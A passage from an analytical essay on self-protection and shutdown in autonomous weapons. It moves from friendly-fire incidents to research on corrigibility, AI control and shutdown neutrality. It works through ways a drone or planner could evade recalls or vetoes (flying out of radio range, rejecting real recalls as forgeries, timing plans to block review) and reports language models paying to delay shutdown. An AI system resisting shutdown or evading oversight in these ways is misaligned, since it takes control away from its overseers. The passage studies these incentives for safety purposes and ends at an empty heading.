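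### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Within days of the accident, the Americans had changed how they operated the Patriot, and the change contributed to a second accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

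An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements happen too fast for operators to handle manually.

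After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself and destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

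An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. The standby order had given the word "ready" a second meaning that depended on a mode setting at another site. The equipment did what the officer's order now implied, which he had misunderstood.

This second shootdown was probably not self-protection. The false track was of a ballistic missile, which the Patriot's mission was to stop, so a battery without a self-defence rule would have fired too. Wrong labels and automatic firing can kill a friendly pilot even without such a rule, and adding one creates another situation in which this can happen.

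Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft were rare per sortie but common per engagement. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 30 days. The two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, which most engineers would consider a low error rate. But they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or nearly one in five. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, many of the alarms from even a good classifier are false. Anyone certifying a drone's interceptor would need to know how many harmless objects it will meet for each real missile, which depends on the war rather than the drone.

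In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army recommended manual operation, safe areas for friendly aircraft and "every effort" to avoid batteries working alone. It also acknowledged that the Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. The Defense Science Board later asked for more operator control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still had not fully grasped how much the Patriot's surroundings differ from Safeguard's.

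The Defense Science Board mentions a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

### A gun that fired at a decoy

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It has its own radar and, in automatic mode, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects by itself. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett was near the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions on the coast. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the crew of a British destroyer saw smoke on shore and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up.

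Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The chaff drifted down between Missouri and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to it and fired. Some of the rounds hit Missouri. TWZ cites a Navy statement that the battleship suffered only "superficial damage".

Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a weaker source, reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries. It also says the gun fired during a real attack, when an Iraqi Silkworm missile passed close behind Missouri and HMS Gloucester shot it down. *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, a short page by the U.S. Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, does not mention Phalanx, so it does not resolve the disagreement. In both versions, the gun fired at a friendly ship's decoy.

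Chaff is designed to look like a target, so Phalanx may shoot at it. Both systems worked as their makers intended, and testing either ship alone would not have revealed the problem. Such combinations would be harder to test in groups of drones. Ten drones that each carry decoys and an interceptor form 45 pairs, and in each pair, either drone's interceptor could cause this kind of accident by firing at the other's decoys.

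Putting people in charge of firing does not remove the danger. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting the first aircraft and narrowly missing the second. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports from the Navy's investigation that those aboard had treated a contact as an incoming anti-ship missile. The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer in the strike group who noticed that the contact was marked as friendly. Both launches happened within about a minute, roughly the time the Patriot crew had in 2003.

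### Tanks with soldiers beside them

An active protection system defends a vehicle much as Phalanx defends a ship. Small radars on the hull detect an approaching rocket or missile, and a computer works out whether it will hit. If so, a launcher fires a countermeasure that destroys or disrupts the warhead a few metres from the armour. Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena both work this way. Other systems only jam the missile's guidance or release smoke, which is much safer for bystanders but does little against an unguided rocket.

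A rocket flying at 250 metres a second from a launcher 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The crew must therefore make their decision when they switch the system on, before anyone knows whether an attack will come, from which direction, or who will be standing there.

When a tank fires a countermeasure at an incoming rocket, the people most likely to be nearby are its own infantry, who walk close to the tank to keep enemy rocket teams away. Fragments from the countermeasure can hit them, as can fragments from the rocket when it breaks up or explodes in the air. Published descriptions of Arena give a danger zone of about 20 to 30 metres for soldiers on foot. Later designs use smaller or more tightly aimed countermeasures to shrink that zone. But a rocket that isn't intercepted also throws out fragments when it explodes against the tank,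 and it may kill the crew inside.

Designers reduce the risk by restricting when the launcher may fire. The computer ignores rockets that are going to miss and slow objects such as birds. The crew can also block a firing sector, an arc around the vehicle, so that the launcher will not shoot into it. An interlock, a switch or circuit that prevents an action while some condition holds, can disable the launcher while a hatch is open and a crew member's head may be outside. It only has to detect the open hatch, which is far easier than recognising a person or telling a Tornado jet from a missile.

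Each restriction leaves a gap in the vehicle's protection. If infantry are walking on the right and the crew blocks that sector, the system won't fire at a rocket coming from the right. Soldiers move much faster than a busy crew updates its settings, so the blocked sector may soon be the wrong one. A commander under fire also has reason to unblock every sector. Armies have published little about how often these systems injure their own troops, so it is hard to judge how well sectors and interlocks work in battle.

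### Mines that punish removal

An anti-handling device protects a mine from people trying to clear it. One common type is a spring-loaded switch under the mine. The mine's weight holds the switch down, and when somebody lifts the mine, the spring releases and sets off an explosion. Armies use these devices to slow enemy engineers, but the switch also sets off an explosion when a humanitarian deminer or a farmer clearing his field lifts the mine.

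Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, defines an anti-handling device as one intended to protect a mine and triggered by an attempt to tamper with it. This is a self-protection objective in the form of a fixed rule, often carried out by a simple metal part. The rule applies no matter who lifts the mine, even after the war is over.

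Article 3(6) of the protocol prohibits the use of a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device is designed so that it can function after the mine itself no longer can. A self-deactivating mine stops working by itself when an essential component, usually a battery, runs out. If its anti-handling device works mechanically or has its own battery, the device may still work after that. The mine then no longer reacts to a passing vehicle, but it can kill a person who picks it up believing it is inactive.

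The rule binds only states that have joined the protocol, and it covers only mines that deactivate themselves. It sets no time limit for an anti-handling device on a mine that stays live for decades. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, but it does not count an anti-vehicle mine as anti-personnel merely because the mine has an anti-handling device.

A mine that still resists removal years after a ceasefire outwardly behaves like a system of the third grade, which has a standing aim of survival that outlasts the mission, but the mine has no aims. The difference hardly matters to the person removing the mine, but it matters a great deal to an engineer, who can measure how long a spring or battery persists and design that persistence out. The drafters could write Article 3(6) in one sentence because a mine's protective function is a separate part with its own lifetime, whereas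 a policy trained to fly, fight and evade has no such part.

### Drones that dodge

Small Russian reconnaissance drones over Ukraine now also carry equipment that makes them evade interceptors without a command from the ground. Militarnyi's *Russians Modify UAVs to Protect Against Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* (2025) describes an extra camera in the wreckage of a ZALA Z16. When its software detects an interceptor, the drone performs a programmed series of sharp turns, apparently to outlast the interceptor's battery. Another drone, the Supercam, uses a radio receiver to detect the strong video signal that an interceptor has to transmit. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems* (2025), the detectors are factory-made and most Supercams already have them.

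Both reports rely on one Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhiy Flash, though the recovered camera is physical evidence. The drones observe rather than attack, and an evasive turn is much less dangerous than an interceptor missile. The turn is still the closest thing in service to the detour that a drone learned in the earlier example, but a programmer chose this manoeuvre. The camera uses machine vision, which usually means software trained on images. That training affects what the drone recognises as a threat, but the response is a fixed rule, as in the Patriot. A false alarm would make the drone turn repeatedly over whatever was below. Neither report describes a drone leaving its assigned area or ignoring its operator to save itself.

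### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Two reports from 2026 concern weapons that chose their own targets. The first, made public on 10 June, describes a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and attacked them without human input. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two deaths.

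The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with a commercial interest in showing that such drones work. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim and officially says it does not field weapons of this kind.

The second case left more evidence. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick out its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself. It hit a wall on the way in.

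The investigators found cameras and small commercial Nvidia computers on the drones, but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. These facts would also fit a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and uses its camera to navigate. The best evidence of autonomous targeting is the software, which Ukrainian officials say was unencrypted and showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. No independent expert has publicly confirmed their reading of it. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

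No witness or official in either case describes a drone protecting itself by evading fire, striking someone who threatened it or breaking off an attack. In Zaporizhzhia the operators had chosen a petrol station as the target, so the mission endangered civilians from the start. A drone better at protecting itself might have avoided the wall and reached the propane.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a binding treaty, sees a wider danger in machine-learning weapons, which he argues can adapt in real time and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. Ayeza Areej shares much of his concern, but writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that neither Ukrainian case involved AI adapting to battlefield data. Her reading fits the published evidence better. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia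 drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training a drone to recognize a propane tank does not give it a goal of surviving.

### How much the lack of reports proves

Wrong labels and the firing rules attached to them caused the deaths in the Patriot cases. Nothing in the inquiries suggests that a weapon had acquired a new goal, and hand-written software gave it no way to acquire one. The cases are evidence that self-protection can kill people who pose no threat, but they do not bear on whether a trained weapon would develop a standing aim to survive.

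The newer drones are a poor test of self-protection because, like a loitering munition, they only have to survive until impact. Nobody could have seen them defy a recall either, because the ones near Bakhmut had cut their link and the one in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive an order. The sample is also very small. Even if someone had watched all ten drones in the Bakhmut test and seen no self-protective behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% per drone.

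Secrecy also limits the record. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified. The military took more than 20 months to release its investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown, according to a newspaper report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and the Bakhmut test was not made public for about two years. The Tornado case is well documented largely because the victims belonged to an ally, whose investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. There is no such inquiry when a Ukrainian test kills Russian soldiers. If one of the drones had swerved to save itself and hit the wrong person, its explosion would have destroyed much of the evidence, and because the drones had no video link, there would have been no recording on the ground.

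## Constraints written into the objective

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the late 2000s that an unmanned weapon could wait in such cases. He says a robot needs little or no drive to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

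Engineers can follow Arkin by taking self-protection out of the weapon's objective. Other researchers have proposed subtler changes that would leave a machine with little to gain from resisting shutdown. They tested these ideas on gridworlds and language models, if at all, so for now engineers have to calculate how each would work in a weapon.

### Leaving survival out

Arkin is right about the example drone on its way home. With the radar destroyed and no reward for surviving, it gains nothing by firing at an unidentified object, so even a small penalty for harming bystanders keeps it from firing. On the way to the radar, the same drone fires once the estimated probability that the object is hostile reaches about 56%, because it can't carry out the strike if it is destroyed first. An unmanned Patriot battery would have had a similar reason to fire at the Tornado, since the battery still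 had ballistic missiles to stop.

Some commentators claim more broadly that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) answer with co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Engineers could keep survival in the objective but rank it last, after avoiding harm and completing the mission. Under a strict ranking, the drone would compare its options by the first criterion and use each later one only to break ties. It would never abandon an attack just to save itself, but it would still protect itself when the attack depended on its survival. In those cases, survival would in effect rank as high as the mission.

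Putting harm avoidance first causes a different problem. The drone could not fire at an object that was 99.9% certain to be a missile, and it could hardly attack the radar, since a harmless person might be nearby. Its makers would have to let it disregard small risks, say those below 5%, and when the risk was that small, the drone would again do whatever best served the mission.

A large enough penalty for harm does produce the restraint Arkin wants. The outbound drone still has 70 points to gain from the strike, so the penalty has to be 630 points instead of 90 to make it hold fire until it is 90% sure. A mission worth twice as much needs twice the penalty. Fourie concludes from his Aristotelian analysis that people should manage instrumental goals instead of expecting to eliminate them. This calculation supports his conclusion, because the makers can delete the survival term but still have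 to adjust the penalty to each mission.

### Smaller survival terms and shorter missions

Makers who want some self-protection can cap the survival term. How low the cap must be depends on what the drone may be ordered to do. With the figures used earlier, the drone will carry through its attack if the survival term is below 140 points, and hold its position under fire if it is below 250. It needs a cap of 10 to hold fire on the way home until it is 90% sure. A stranded drone won't blow itself up under any positive cap.

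The cap also has to apply to the whole flight, because a bonus of only 0.1 points per second adds up to 720 points over a two-hour mission, before discounting. As the earlier survival-bonus calculation showed, even a small reward per step can make a drone delay its strike.

Limiting the mission itself addresses the other source of self-protection. The campaign planner in the earlier example lost 250 points if someone shut it down with 50 days left. If its makers score each day separately, at 5 points a day, it loses at most 5 points from a shutdown. The penalty for resisting needs to exceed only 5 points instead of 250. In a related proposal, David Dalrymple gives a machine a time-bounded utility function, under which it prefers to shut down after a certain period.

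But a deadline makes the final minutes more dangerous. Suppose the drone is 60% sure that it has found the right radar, and that it gains 100 points for attacking the right radar and loses 90 for attacking the wrong object. Attacking at once has an expected value of 60 − 36 = 24 points. With an hour left, the drone can make a second pass that settles the question and uses fuel worth 10 points. That option has an expected value of 60 − 10 = 50 points, so the drone looks again. With no time left, it attacks, because 24 points is more than the zero it would get for not attacking.

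Bengio and colleagues also suggest limiting what a system can do and what information it has. A drone whose software cannot aim at friendly positions cannot shoot its operator, and a drone with no concept of an operator cannot plan to circumvent one. The second limit is harder to apply to a weapon because its makers want it to have very little information about people who can stop it, but a good deal about people it might hit by mistake.

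Designers could go further and reward the end of the run. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, devised by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, that receives negative rewards everywhere except in a "death" state, where the reward is zero, so it shuts down as soon as it can. A drone with that objective would crash on take-off, like the one whose trainers penalized it for every step. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose designing such a machine so that it can reach shutdown only by doing useful work. In a weapon, this would work only if there were no quicker way to be shut down, and an armed drone could probably get its operators to switch it off by flying towards their base.

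### Paying the drone for a recall

The obvious way to make a drone obey a recall is to penalise it for disobeying. For the drone without a survival term, attacking on its final approach is worth an expected 70 points and turning back is worth nothing. A 100-point penalty for ignoring a recall reduces the expected value of attacking after a recall to −30, so the drone turns back.

The penalty works only if the drone receives the recall. If the operator recalls the drone on 30% of missions, a drone within radio range averages 0.7 × 70 = 49 points. A drone behind a ridge, where no signal can reach it, averages 70. Flying behind the ridge would therefore raise its average score as long as the extra fuel used deducts less than 21 points. Thorstad distinguishes the requirement that a machine shut down on request from the requirement that it not try to prevent the request. A penalty for disobedience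 can make the machine obey requests it receives while giving it a reason to prevent them.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, is meant to satisfy both. It adds a correction to a machine's objective so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. In the example, the drone receives 70 points when the operator recalls it, so it averages 70 points within radio range whether or not a recall comes, and gains nothing by hiding behind the ridge.

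Nate Soares and colleagues examined this idea in their 2015 paper setting out the problem of corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown without working against them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that this approach can at best produce a robot that has no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues wanted more than this. Their criteria, listed by Thorstad, include that the system should tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down as it changes.

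An indifferent drone has no such tendency. If its receiver fails and switching to the spare loses 1 point, it leaves the receiver broken. If flying through a valley without radio reception saves fuel worth 10 points, it takes that route just to save the fuel, and can no longer be recalled. It also has no reason to keep enough fuel to come home, because it gets the 70 points when it is recalled, whether or not it returns safely. Its makers can add rewards for a working link and a fuel reserve, but they have to think of each one.

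The reward for accepting a recall also has to be exactly right. If the software values the attack at 50 points when it is worth 70, the drone loses 20 points by being recalled and will give up as many as 20 to avoid it. If the software values the attack at 90, the drone gains 20 points from a recall and has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by heading for a town. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent meeting six conditions reliably prevents its shutdown button from being pressed when it prefers to keep running, and reliably causes the button to be pressed when it prefers to stop. One condition is that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button as such.

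### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a different remedy in 2016. They called a learning algorithm safely interruptible if being interrupted during training does not teach it to avoid or seek interruption. Q-learning has this property, and SARSA, another standard algorithm, can be modified to have it.

SARSA and Q-learning both estimate the value of each action from what follows it. SARSA uses the action that the agent actually took next, even if an operator forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent took it.

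Suppose the drone trains on two routes. On the open route it is within radio range, and the operator sends it home 30% of the time. The ridge route has no recalls but loses 10 points for extra fuel. SARSA values the open route at 49 points and the ridge route at 60, so it learns to stay out of radio range. Q-learning values the open route at 70, as if nobody had ever recalled the drone, so it takes that route. Rainbow, which ignored the off-switch button in DeepMind's gridworld, is based on Q-learning.

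Safe interruptibility is one of the few of these proposals that researchers have tested on learning agents. It prevents a drone from learning to avoid recalls as a result of experiencing them, but it does nothing about a planner that can predict a recall from its model of the operator and calculate how much the recall would set back its objective. The method also assumes that the interruption overrides the drone's own choice, so some other mechanism has to turn the aircraft around.

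A drone trained this way also learns nothing from a recall, even though its operator may have had a good reason for it. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem similarly leaves out what a shutdown request can tell a machine. He argues that the request is a credible sign that carrying on would be dangerous, and that a machine that takes it as one may prefer to stop. He compares such a machine to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to.

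### Asking an operator who may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this idea precise in a model called the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and let the human decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the drone has found a radar. Attacking it has a 60% chance of being right, which earns 10 points, and a 40% chance of being a disaster, which loses 20 points, perhaps because a field hospital has opened nearby. Attacking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average. Switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed operator approves only the good attacks, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

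Operators make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision at rate e, whichever the right decision is, asking is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e.

This is positive when e is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, the drone does better to switch itself off, which is a harmless failure. The result is different when the drone is more confident.

| Chance that attacking is right | Value of attacking without asking | Value of asking a perfect operator | Asking pays if the operator's error rate is below | Otherwise the drone |
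|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | attacks without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | attacks without asking |

Once the drone is 99% confident, an operator who is wrong one time in 30 is no longer worth asking. But the drone's confidence may be mistaken, as the Patriot's label was, and the operator is there to catch such mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a fully rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is best only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to accept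 shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and a robot facing a human who is not fully rational will keep its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is optimistic for war. Under one version of their formula, an operator would wrongly refuse the good attack 27% of the time but wrongly approve the disastrous one only 12% of the time. Asking the operator is then worth about 3.4 points.

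A hurried operator may instead approve too much, as the Patriot crew did. Suppose such an operator wrongly refuses 5% of good attacks and wrongly approves 80% of bad ones. The overall error rate is 35%, below the limit of 43%, but asking is worth 5.7 − 6.4 = −0.7 points. A single error rate can therefore overstate an operator's usefulness. Asking an operator who approves everything is worth −2 points, the same as not asking.

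Deception is worse because the enemy chooses where the mistakes fall. If a decoy and some false radio traffic convince the operator that the hospital is a radar site and the radar site a hospital, every decision the operator makes is wrong, and asking is worth −8 points. The enemy will try hardest to deceive the operator when the stakes are highest, which is when people are most reliable under the model's assumptions. Error rates measured in peacetime exercises would not reflect this. If the drone's makers respond by programming it to assume a high error rate, they give it a reason to ignore people who may be right when it is confident in its own judgment.

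The off-switch game is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on the robot being uncertain about its objective. A drone trained on 100 points per radar has no such uncertainty, since the points are its reward. To get the benefit of the game, its makers have to train it so that a recall lowers its estimate of what the attack is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which sees the human's choices as random has no incentive to ask. Recalling the drone at random in a simulator would teach it that recalls are unrelated to the attack's value, so the simulated operator has to recall it from bad attacks more often than from good ones.

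### Neutral about how long it runs

Another proposal makes the machine neutral about how long it runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a good 20-minute flight to a bad one, but has no preference between a 20-minute flight and a two-hour one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give up anything to change the chances of a longer or shorter run. It should therefore have no reason to give up anything to resist shutdown.

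In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. The reward also counts each score as a share of the best possible score for that length, so collecting one of one available coin earns as much as collecting five of five. The agent earns the most by varying the length at random and scoring as high as it can within each run. An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested the method only on simple agents in gridworlds.

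The newer gridworld agents could press a button to delay their shutdown. The researchers scored the agents' neutrality from 0 to 1. With two lengths of time to choose from, an agent scores 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. On new gridworlds, agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents trained with the new reward also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen.

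The team corrected its results for language models after finding that the order of the answer options had partly produced some of the earlier figures, and it reran the experiments with larger models. The version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* updated on 7 October 2026 gives the new results for four models. In the main test, a model could put effort into delaying its shutdown, which lowered the quality of its work at either shutdown time but raised its expected score. In one example, the model is writing a summary of a legal case and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown. Reducing that chance would lower its score by 2 points whenever the shutdown came but raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, and a neutral model would decline to do it.

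| Model | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary training | Paid to delay shutdown, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

Neutrality training moved all four models in the intended direction, but each still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds of cases or more. When the delay brought only a small gain, the rates after training were between 45% and 73%. The models were trained only on choices with guaranteed outcomes, while the test involved probabilities, so some carry-over is encouraging, though the remaining rates are high. The models also chose only between written options and did not act on a real shutdown mechanism.

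Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent pass up large gains. He imagines an agent that can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button, stay for five steps and collect two. An ordinary agent would press the button, but a neutral one would press it only half the time, even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with others that run for the same time, and they accept that this is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. They expect neutral agents to be useful in real deployments, where the agent doesn't choose when it stops, but they haven't yet tested this.

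The drawback is more specific for a weapon, because being shot down also ends a run. In an earlier example, a detour around a missile battery used 10 points' worth of fuel and raised the drone's chance of arriving from 60% to 90%. If both routes take the same time, a drone that survives scores 90 with the detour and 100 without it, and a drone that is shot down scores −10 with the detour and 0 without it. The detour scores lower for either length of run, so a neutral drone flies straight past the battery and averages 60 points instead of 80. For the same reason, it would not risk harming a bystander to stay in the air longer, which is the restraint Arkin hoped for. Its makers could try to train neutrality towards the operator's shutdown alone and count destruction by the enemy as a failed run of full length. The published experiments did not include that distinction.

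A neutral drone might also pass its target to another drone before obeying a recall, so the attack would continue. In the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a reply concedes that neutrality alone does not prevent an agent from creating helpers, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too. But a neighbouring drone that had received no recall would continue the attack whether or not it was neutral.

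### Charging for side effects and evasion

Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage damage in general, including kinds the designers forgot to list. The training software compares the world after the agent's actions with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and subtracts points for the difference. Disabling an off switch creates a difference from the baseline, so the agent loses points even if nobody mentioned off switches. Researchers have tried such penalties mostly in gridworlds and simple games.

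A weapon's mission is to cause a large, irreversible effect. Suppose destroying the radar earns 100 points and counts as 60 units of change. Killing the crew of a missile launcher counts as 20 units and would add 70 points to the expected value of the strike. To deter the drone from killing the crew, the penalty must exceed 3.5 points per unit. The penalty for destroying the radar would then exceed 210 points, so the drone would never attack. The designers therefore have to exempt the radar and any other effect the mission requires, which means writing much of the list that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

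It is also hard to choose a baseline for an aircraft. A factory robot can usually do nothing safely, but an aircraft that does nothing eventually crashes. If a drone that did nothing would have crashed into a village, the real drone can crash there without penalty. The designers could use a flight home as the baseline, but they would have to choose the route, and a route past a missile battery would carry its own risks.

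Clark treats the operator's power to intervene as a negative term in the machine's own calculation. If an override would lower its expected score, the machine has an incentive to make one less likely. Including people's welfare in the objective does not remove this incentive, because the machine can weaken its overseers' control without hurting anyone, for example by influencing them or by making itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

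Earlier writers on corrigibility had asked for machines that do not manipulate their overseers. Clark also calculates how strongly a benevolent objective would discourage a machine from taking control from them, and shows when it would be too weak to prevent this. Suppose a system's goal is the welfare of a million people, ten of whom can override it. If every person counts equally and only those ten lose anything, eliminating their welfare reduces the total by only 0.001%. Any larger gain from avoiding overrides would outweigh that loss. The result depends on those assumptions and, like his reply to Gallow, on the machine predicting no benefit from being corrected.

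With the campaign planner, this could happen without any violence. Its makers might penalise civilian deaths heavily, and it might plan very carefully to avoid them, but it could still deliver each day's plan so late that no officer had time to reject it. Clark writes that the aim should be to keep the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". Scoring each day separately means the planner loses little from a veto. Penalising evasion is harder, because the makers must first recognise late delivery as evasion. Clark's paper analyses the incentive but does not offer a tested design.

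### Real and forged recalls

All these proposals assume that the order comes from somebody entitled to give it. An enemy with a transmitter can send home a drone that accepts every recall, but a drone designed to resist doubtful recalls may also resist real ones.

Suppose the operator recalls the drone on 5% of missions and the enemy transmits a forged recall on another 20%. If the drone can't tell them apart, obeying every recall lets the enemy cancel a fifth of its missions, while ignoring them all leaves the operator unable to call it back. Obeying a forged recall forfeits an attack worth 70 points. Because forged recalls are four times as common as genuine ones, obeying is worthwhile only if ignoring a genuine recall would lose more than 280 points. That may be true if the recall is meant to save a hospital, but not if it is meant to save fuel.

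Authentication would make it harder for an enemy to misuse the recall command. In their tests of software agents, Biyani and colleagues used digital signatures, which are created with a private key and checked with a public one. A drone would carry only the public key, so an enemy who captured the drone could not use that key to sign a recall. The signature in the tests covered the request, the task and the time of issue. If recalls were signed the same way, a drone could also reject a genuine one that the enemy had recorded the day before or intercepted on its way to another aircraft and then replayed.

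Some genuine recalls would still fail the check. If jamming garbles 2% of them, the drone ignores a genuine recall on one in 1,000 missions. It cannot simply obey recalls that fail the check, because forged ones outnumber genuine ones among them by 200 to 1. Obeying them would improve its score only if the penalty for ignoring a genuine recall were more than 14,000 points. The operator can resend the recall, which helps if the jamming is brief.

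The evidence that a signature makes an AI agent reject false orders is limited. In the two benchmark settings, every check that the agents completed confirmed a genuine order, and false stop orders appeared only in the runs without a signature check. The tests therefore measured how often agents with a signature check obey genuine orders, but not how well they resist false ones. Biyani and colleagues also made the check optional, and some agents called an order suspicious without using it.

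If a weapon's learned policy judges the signature on a recall, it gains 70 points on the final approach whenever it classifies a real recall as a forgery, so training will tend to make it classify recalls as forgeries. A separate program that isn't rewarded for the attack doesn't have this incentive.

A signature can stop an enemy from forging a recall order, but the enemy can still jam the link, so the drone's makers have to decide beforehand what it does when it receives no signal. If it returns home, jamming has the same effect as a forged recall. If it continues the mission, the operator can't recall it while the link is jammed. In the reported test near Bakhmut, the drones cut the link themselves and continued.

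## Limits enforced outside the learned controller

A program that gets no reward for an attack has no incentive to dismiss a genuine recall as a forgery. Engineers can apply the same separation to every limit on a mission. In this approach, called runtime assurance, they leave the learned policy unchanged and put a simpler, verified controller between it and the drone's controls. The simpler controller takes over when the learned one is about to break a limit, so the drone stays in its permitted area even when its reward favours leaving.

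*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides a run time assurance system into a monitor, which watches the aircraft and the commands it receives, and a backup controller, which replaces those commands when necessary. The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, engineers don't have to analyse the network to prove that the limit holds, or repeat the proof after retraining it.

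### The drone at the edge of its box

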